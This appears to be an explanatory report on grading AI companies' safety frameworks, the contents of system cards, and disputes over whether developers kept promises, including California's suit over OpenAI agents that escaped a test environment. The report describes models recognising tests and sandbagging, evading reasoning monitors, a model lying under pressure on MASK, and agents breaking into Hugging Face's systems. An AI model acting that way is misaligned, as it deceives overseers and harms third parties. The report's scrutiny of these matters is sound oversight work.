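Neither organisation reports how closely its graders agreed before they combined their views. At SaferAI, one researcher initially scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. This process makes the scores more consistent but does not show whether a second team working alone would have produced similar scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from reviewers who all gave a C or from a B and a D.

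SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing its reasoning, so anyone who doubts a score can read the passage behind it. A single judgement can affect the ranking. The criterion on covering known risks makes up 5 percent of the total, so raising a company's score on it from 50 to 75 adds 1.25 points, slightly more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

The rankings also depend on the weights, which SaferAI set according to its own view of what is important. It does not test alternatives in its discussion of the study's limitations. By a rough calculation from the published scores, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if governance counted for less than about 19 percent instead of 25, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Without governance, G42 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, which would tie at 23 percent. OpenAI would stay ahead of Meta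 and Google DeepMind under any weighting, because it scores higher than both on all four dimensions.

G42's third place also calls for caution because SaferAI, which graded the frameworks, helped write G42's, as the study discloses. The scores may still be right, and G42 does make some unusually firm promises, including an annual external audit. But a framework is likely to do well under a marking scheme if the same organization worked on both.

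### Promises, practice and borrowed standards

SaferAI's method grades companies on what they write, regardless of what they do afterwards. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. A careful company that publishes little can also score below a careless one that publishes a lot. The team responds that developers should document their practices publicly, because outsiders cannot rely on commitments they have never seen.

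SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted system cards and research papers as well as frameworks. By July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports, it was assessing frameworks against 65 criteria. SaferAI says that large companies publish more, which could have inflated their scores, and that a paper may describe something a company did only once. These are good reasons to grade frameworks separately, but the resulting grades don't measure what companies do.

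The institute tries to supply one by grading the tests that companies have actually run. But it still depends largely on the companies' own accounts and says it must assume that official reports are truthful, so its reviewers can notice when a test is missing but not when a company has misreported one.

A promise can also be clear but bad. In the virology example, a company that held back its model at 60 correct answers out of 100 could earn the same mark for having a numerical threshold as one that did so only at 95. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria mostly detect whether a process exists and cannot show whether the company designed it well.

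Critics could also object that standards from nuclear power and aviation do not suit AI. Those industries improved their practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. AI developers have no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so any probability they gave for one might be little more than a guess. The team calls its benchmark aspirational and says low scores may be natural in such a young field. It also argues that developers cannot rely on learning from accidents if one could do irreversible harm.

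The objection is fair for risk analysis, where some of the necessary methods may not exist, but weak for governance, because a company needs no new science to appoint an internal auditor. It also cannot explain the gap between the median score of 18 percent and the 54 percent for the companies' best practices combined, because AI companies have made every promise counted in the higher score.

### Grades and the safety of a model

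A high score from SaferAI means that a company has made more specific public promises than its peers, which gives outsiders more to hold it to. The score doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are. Cohere scored 8 percent because its framework is thin, but its models could still pose less catastrophic risk than those of a higher-scoring developer with more capable systems. The institute's summer report describes how Mythos, a model from top-ranked Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them.

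A grade for risk assessment reflects how well a company tested its model, so a company that tested thoroughly and found a serious danger could deserve a higher grade than one that tested badly and found nothing. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends using the Index to compare how companies are governed rather than to rank their products.

The overall grade also covers matters that have little to do with any current model. Existential safety, for instance, makes up a sixth of the grade, and no company scored above a D on it in December. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. That criticism is serious, but it would not help a hospital choose among today's models.

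Grades go out of date quickly, too. The December edition judged Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stopped collecting evidence before either company released its next leading model. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. That version received the only 100 percent among their 780 scores, for its fixed testing intervals, which the new policy dropped.

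## What do developers report once the tests are done, and what do they leave out?

A company can earn a high grade for its framework before it has tested anything. Readers need the reports it writes after testing to find out what happened when it tested a particular model, and some of these reports let outsiders check much more than others.

In the virology example, the model scored 66, above the limit of 60. A full system card would include the score, the limit and the test conditions, but a bare transparency report under SB 53 might omit all three. In a risk report, the company would argue that its filters and monitoring made the remaining danger acceptable, but readers would often need the system card for the evidence. While only the company's own staff were using the model, state officials might learn the score from the confidential summary of internal use, but the public would not.

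Companies also split their arguments about risk between documents. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to its August Risk Report for the reasons. The public version of that report has redactions.

System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three days that month. The company corrected some health scores after finding a faulty test configuration, removed a comparison chart, and added appendices on two other models and a new agent product. Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent after finding 11 cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. Both companies list their changes publicly, but readers still need the original version to see what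 a company had disclosed on the day of release.

### Cyber capability in four companies' reports

The table compares reporting on cyber capability because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all cover it. It draws on OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, with one detail from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. For Google, it uses Google DeepMind's safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, a third-party summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and earlier reporting catalogued in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For xAI, it uses the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and the later card for Grok 4.6.

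The Anthropic and xAI entries describe the opening summaries of their cards. A dash means that a point is unclear from the summaries and published accounts, so the company may still have disclosed it elsewhere. Google's entries cover older models than the others, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published newer cards in November.

| Question | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | xAI, Grok 4.20 and 4.6 |
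|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threshold stated? | Yes, in full | Not in the summary | Two levels named: alert and critical | Grok 4.20 card refers to xAI's framework |
| Are the tests named? | Yes, six automated tests and further expert-led ones | Five in the Opus 5 card | Yes, in earlier reporting | A subsection for each test in the Grok 4.6 card |
| Is elicitation described? | Yes, in detail for the expert-led tests | — | Yes, in earlier reporting | Only that xAI normally tested the final version |
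| Is there a baseline? | Earlier model | Earlier models | Other models, in earlier reporting | — |
| Was the deciding result identified in advance? | The kind of result, but no score | Not in the summary | — | — |
| Are outside evaluators' role and access disclosed? | Yes, with the evaluator named | UK AI Security Institute named for Opus 5 | Outside testers not named for Gemini 3 Pro | — |

OpenAI's card allows the closest check. It restates OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The text of the card gives no cut-off score for the six automated tests. Astra scored 100 percent on one of them, ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw that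 it recalled.

The expert-led tests came closer to the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra source code, research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, and barred the supervising experts from offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also broke through the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

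That is two systems, and the threshold refers to "many". Irregular, an outside security company, provided some evidence from a wider range of systems. It reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A sceptic could therefore argue that Astra fell short of Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating. Readers can see much of the evidence, but not how OpenAI weighed it.

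In GPT-5.6's card, OpenAI explained that it rated the model below Critical because the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. In August, before the final decision on Astra, OpenAI restated this threshold and said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. Outsiders therefore knew in advance what kind of result would change the rating, but not how many systems Astra would have to break into or how long it could take to do so.

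OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests that inform its Critical cyber rating from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results count. But the division appears in the same document as the results, so it can't show that OpenAI decided which tests would count before it saw the scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts on recently disclosed browser flaws, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Both models were rated Critical, so the increase did not change the rating.

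In its summary, Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with earlier models but doesn't say what level of cyber ability would be too dangerous. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card, and Anthropic sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". The comparison is less informative because Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic does include some unflattering results. When tested as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

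For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several high-impact attacks, then considered how far AI could reduce those costs. ConductAtlas reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capability but not its critical level. Announcing both levels lets outsiders see that a model is approaching the critical one. But Google did not name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Mowshowitz objected that this left nothing to verify. Without the names, outsiders cannot judge the testers' competence or ask them to confirm Google's account.

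xAI describes the main purpose of its Grok 4.6 card as setting out the model's capabilities "in quantitative and objective terms", and it lists cyber among several safety domains. It also specifies that the results come from the final deployed version unless it states otherwise. This is a useful detail because a company could otherwise report a test of an earlier and weaker version.

Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that outsiders should be able to follow a company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. OpenAI's cyber chapter comes fairly close to this standard for the capability rating, but less close for the safeguards. The public text on safeguards summarises a longer internal report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were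 sufficient.

Outside evaluators can also disclose flaws in their own work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI disclosed that, because of a configuration error, the models started further inside the network than intended. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a network once inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

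### Two standards for disclosure

McCaslin and colleagues (2025) were concerned that outsiders often had too little information to judge the quality of developers' tests of chemical and biological capability, so they proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria, grouped into six categories, include how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how the developer interpreted the score. The team also wrote examples of good reporting. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to assess a finished report.

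OpenAI's account of a biology test called TroubleshootingBench shows how informative this kind of detail can be. Scientists with doctorates wrote 156 questions about mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online. Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. Because OpenAI reported both scores, readers can see that refusals made a large difference but that Astra exceeded the threshold either way. If the threshold had been 55 percent, reporting only the lower score would have made the model look safe.

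Full reporting doesn't prove that a company made its rules before testing. OpenAI used four tests to assess whether Astra had reached Critical for biology, and reported a threshold and a score for each. Astra scored below all four thresholds. But three of the tests were new, so readers saw their thresholds and Astra's scores at the same time. OpenAI says it was working on replacements for its older tests before it began testing Astra, but it also calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

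*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. All three came out before the standard, so gaps in them don't show that the developers ignored it. Researchers could use these reports as a baseline for later ones.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the same companies did not necessarily become 17 points less transparent.

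Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers infer that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little reason to earn a high one. Companies also scored considerably higher when they prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into it.

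A good score on the Transparency Index is weak evidence that a company reported its weapons tests properly, because those tests are only a small part of what the index covers. STREAM is more useful for judging those reports, but version 1 covers only chemical and biological tests, so a report that met all 28 criteria could still include nothing comparable on cyberattacks or misalignment.

### Reasons for withholding

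Some test results are dangerous to publish. OpenAI reported what Astra achieved and how long it took, but withheld the names of the browser and operating system Astra attacked, the exact configurations, and the details of the attacks, because the software might still have the flaws. That risk is a good reason to redact part of a result, at least until the software's makers have fixed the flaws. It does not justify hiding the plan, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing in advance that OpenAI will ask a model to break into a hardened browser.

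A plan for assessing biological risk can itself contain hazardous information. OpenAI tests its safeguards against three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shares the scenarios only with selected outsiders. This caution is right, but OpenAI could still publish how many times testers would have to get past the safeguards before it held back a model, since that number does not reveal the pathogen.

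Companies also keep test questions secret so that future models can't learn the answers in training. Astra's use of a remembered flaw on ExploitBench shows that this concern is real, but it only justifies withholding the questions. The virology company could keep all 100 questions private and still publish the threshold of 60 in March and the score of 66 in May.

Trade secrets can justify withholding more of the result. One of OpenAI's tests of AI research ability uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments, and another involves writing code for its own hardware. Publishing the tasks would show competitors what OpenAI is working on. Even a score could be commercially sensitive if it showed how far ahead of its rivals an unreleased model was. Publishing a threshold reveals much less, because competitors learn what result would worry the company but not how close its models are to reaching it.

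The security argument for withholding details is strongest for safeguards, because people who know how a filter works may find it easier to evade. A company can reasonably leave the filter's design out of both the plan and the results, but it has less reason to hide the standard the filter must meet. Readers also lose more from these redactions than from others, because the missing details may include the evidence that persuaded the company to release the model.

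Companies also have reason to say little because anything specific could be used against them in court, though they are less likely to give this reason in public. SB 53 does not list it as a ground for redaction. Fear of lawsuits may discourage honest risk reports as well as precise plans, and a legislature could reasonably protect companies that admit problems in good faith. But that fear is a poor reason to hide a threshold, because outsiders need the threshold to hold the company to its promise.

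### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete report can mislead if the model recognised the test and behaved differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A model with this ability might follow the rules more carefully than in ordinary use, or it might "sandbag", which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

This weakens some results much more than others. A model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards its results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. A low score on a dangerous task is less reassuring if the model could have done better, and so is good behaviour in an alignment test. The findings that permit a release are therefore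 often the ones it weakens most.

Developers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a low count can be misleading. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor by that measure. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic cautioned that other analysis suggested the model could often distinguish tests from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized". The model may simply have become less likely to mention it.

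OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it. It clarified that it was measuring only what the model wrote in its reasoning, and that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This finding does not show that Astra did so in the tests behind its safety ratings.

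GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that without a change of course, future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations. One increase between two models is weak evidence for "always", but it is a good reason to give reassuring results less weight. He also noticed that the model's scores had dropped slightly on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability and raised the possibility of sandbagging, but said he was more worried about sandbagging in general than about those particular scores.

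An unexplained result in the earlier Astra card shows how little readers can learn from a low score. On a test of predicting which proteins would bind to a target, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent, while the generally more capable Astra scored 0.0 percent, as did a version of Astra without refusal training. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some interim versions of the model inferred from a label in the test environment that each question had only one correct answer. That clue should have made the test easier, so it does not explain the zero. The published score is consistent with Astra lacking the ability, answering too cautiously or holding back.

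A possible argument against publishing thresholds is that a model could learn the limit during training and deliberately score just below it. No developer has reported this, and a company could try to keep its plan out of the training data. It could also state in the plan how it will treat a low score when there are signs that the model suspects a test. Suppose the virology model scored 58, below the limit of 60, but its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. If the company had promised in March to treat such a score as inconclusive, it would have to investigate before release. Without that promise, it could report that the model was below the limit, and readers might never learn about the suspicion.

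## Do developers follow the plans they publish?

Leading developers usually publish the reports they promise, although in 2025 some reports came weeks late and OpenAI released one model without a system card. Since SB 53 took effect, disputes have mostly been about what the promises meant and whether the reports contain what the frameworks said they would. The most serious accusation comes from California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging among other things that the company misled the public about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI says the suit singles it out, and no court has ruled on the claim.

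### Counting kept promises

The broadest assessment covers voluntary commitments that predate most of the frameworks. In 2023 the White House got leading AI companies to sign eight of these, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on the commitments to score all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

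The researchers graded disclosures, so a company that had excellent security for its model weights but never described it would get a zero on weights, just as a company with no security would. The study is therefore better evidence of how many promises outsiders can check than of how many the companies kept.

METR's list shows that twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a framework by late 2025, but some of these frameworks were thin at first. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and that a more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline.

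Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises and keeps a public record, called Watchtower, of changes and alleged violations. Watchtower is useful for finding cases, but readers can't use it to calculate what share of promises companies keep, because the Midas Project looks for failures and makes accusations based on them. Gallagher also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks remain limited.

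Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases, which journalists and watchdogs have usually uncovered. The table sorts the main ones by what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Case | The company's side |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025): model card about three weeks after release | The release was experimental |
| Late | Grok 4 (July 2025): model card about six weeks after release | An adviser said xAI had run the tests |
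| Missing | GPT-4.1 (April 2025): no system card | It was not a frontier model |
| Missing | GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (June to September 2026): no risk tiers | OpenAI is confident that it complies with the law |
| Reinterpreted | Gemini 3 Deep Think update (February 2026): no new published evaluation | Tests of the existing model applied |
| Reinterpreted | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026): safeguards allegedly absent | They apply only to models with long-range autonomy |
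| Contradicted | Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025): score above xAI's own limit | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| Contradicted, according to California | OpenAI's assurances about its testing (up to July 2026) | Every major developer has identified the same challenge |

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published a model card about three weeks later. It had told TechCrunch that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. The first version of the card was short and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell from it whether the company had run the tests the framework called for. The "experimental" label is a poor reason to delay a safety report because, although users can reasonably expect more faults in an experimental product,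 the label doesn't prevent anyone from misusing the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This explanation had some merit, since OpenAI's reasoning models were more capable and it published a card for the strongest of them, o3, in the same week. But the same reasoning would let a company decide on the day of release which models its promise covers.

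xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in late August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not released the results. If he was right, xAI had done the work and failed to report it, which is a much smaller failure than releasing an untested model. For six weeks, the public had only his word for which of the two had happened.

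All three explanations would be harder to use now, because SB 53 requires the report by the day of release and defines a frontier model without comparing it to other models. A company could still skip the report for a model below the law's computing threshold, and outsiders often do not know how much computation a company used.

### Narrow readings at Google and xAI

In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a rise of that size seems clearly material.

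When the Midas Project asked for the evaluations, Google said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests of that model applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. The following week, it published a separate model card for a new release, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suggests that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

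The timing makes it plausible that Deep Think was running on a new model but does not prove it, since longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the underlying model. If Google ran the additional tests, it kept its promise to evaluate but did not publish the result. If Deep Think was running on a new frontier model, SB 53 required the report at launch, and a week's delay would have violated the law.

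xAI's case is simpler because its framework contains a number. As Gallagher describes it, a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it does not believe when under pressure, cannot be deployed. One week after publishing this limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9 percent. The company's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

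That explanation is weak. xAI used the test to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and a coding model often works through long tasks with access to other software, where dishonesty could do more damage than in a conversation. Gallagher makes the same objection. xAI might have answered the charge of breaking its word better by admitting that its framework promised very little, since METR found that xAI described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize".

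xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, one point inside the limit. This could be a sign that the limit worked and xAI made the model more honest until it passed. It could also mean that the company trained the model to do well on this particular test. The score alone is consistent with either.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards for a High rating

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

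The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. Much of its evidence came from OpenAI. The company wrote in the introduction to the model's system card that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, according to Gallagher.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the system card that the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It also said that it had no definitive way to assess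 long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's condition makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can break into computers but cannot work alone for long is less likely to carry out a harmful plan of its own, although a person could still misuse it. The condition is less convincing as an account of what OpenAI had promised. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion. If a safeguard applies only to models with a second dangerous ability, readers would expect to find that stated plainly in the framework. OpenAI instead pointed them to a clarification it published with the model in question.

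OpenAI also needed to be right that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company could not show this, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Leading a benchmark does not prove that a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI had no reliable test for long-range autonomy and treated the ability as absent. Anthropic, by contrast, had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when its tests were unclear.

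The critics' reading is stronger, though a court that gave more weight to the purpose of the safeguards could disagree. SB 53's good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but the exemption covers only false statements. It does not obviously excuse a company for failing to follow its own framework because it misunderstood it.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by publishing a short amendment to its framework, as the act allows, to clarify its rule about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for this reason. He described the law as requiring little more than that a company choose a plan, be honest about it and change it openly when necessary.

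The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next accusation concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with SB 53. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) writes that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model in four categories of risk and assign it a "risk tier" from one to three in each, with different safeguards for each tier.

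OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the models' system cards assigned a tier in any category, and the Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law. If a court counted one violation per model, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". On this account, OpenAI assesses risk under the older framework and uses the newer document to explain that work to regulators.

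How well that works depends on the category. For cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the old levels nearly match the new tiers, so a reader can translate Astra's Critical cyber rating into Tier 3. In these categories, OpenAI left out a label but published most of the information.

For manipulation, the accusation looks mistaken. The framework sets no tiers for it, so OpenAI had none to assign.

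The Midas Project's strongest point concerns loss of control. The Preparedness Framework rates only one part of this category, self-improvement, and none of its ratings corresponds to a tier for deception or evading monitoring. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, so it has some basis for arguing that it had not promised a firm classification, but less for arguing that it owed no classification at all.

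OpenAI must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments in its transparency reports, and under SB 53 catastrophic risk includes a model escaping control. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control internally, the result belonged in the summary, even if OpenAI never promised to publish its tiers. If it did not assign one, it seems to have skipped a step in its own framework.

This accusation is better founded than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on interpretation. The promise is precise, so both the failure and the remedy are easy to identify. Anyone can search a system card for a tier, and OpenAI could fix most of the problem with a three-row table.

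### California's investigation

California is investigating OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring whether AI companies comply with California's laws. On 30 September, Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

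Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over cyberattacks carried out by AI models. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight
- deliberately left out or removed, during training and experiments, protections that it builds into its released models
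- assured the public that it ran these sessions under strict control and with constant oversight
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped
- failed to comply with its own internal policies
- admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing
- obstructed the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of

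These are allegations. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents were losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, while the state points to a June case in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

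### Whether the suit depends on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites two older laws, and its opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under older laws, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million, 400 times as much. The state may prefer the older laws because it is also using them to ask for a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money that people lost, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct.

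In principle, the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework was already in force in July, and it covers the risk that internal models will get around oversight. The state would have to identify a step in that framework that OpenAI failed to take. The allegation that OpenAI did not follow its "own internal policies" is close to this, but SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, not its private policies.

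The act's rules on incidents would probably have been less useful. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, considers this a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Most kinds of incident that must be reported under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and a break-in at a software company involves none of these. OpenAI seems to have seen the gap too, since in August it asked California to strengthen the act, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

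The suit relies much more on OpenAI's public statements about safety. The state says OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure research environments that would stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a later passage of the suit, in which the state contrasts these promises with models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive monitors and attack third parties.

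If the state can prove that OpenAI described its oversight as constant, it has a good argument that the description was misleading, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A vaguer statement, such as that OpenAI monitors its models, could be true even though the monitoring failed. The exact wording will matter a lot, as it did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. This law also has no exception for companies that keep their safety frameworks vague, and a general reassurance in a blog post can mislead people as effectively as a formal commitment.

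### OpenAI's reply

In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said that since July the company had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times.

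Other developers face the same problem, which matters for judging whether OpenAI was unusually careless but does not answer the claim of deception. If a company tells the public that its tests are under control when they are not, the statement is misleading even if many competitors are struggling too. OpenAI's work since July is relevant to what a judge should order now, but it is weak evidence of whether the company's earlier assurances were accurate.

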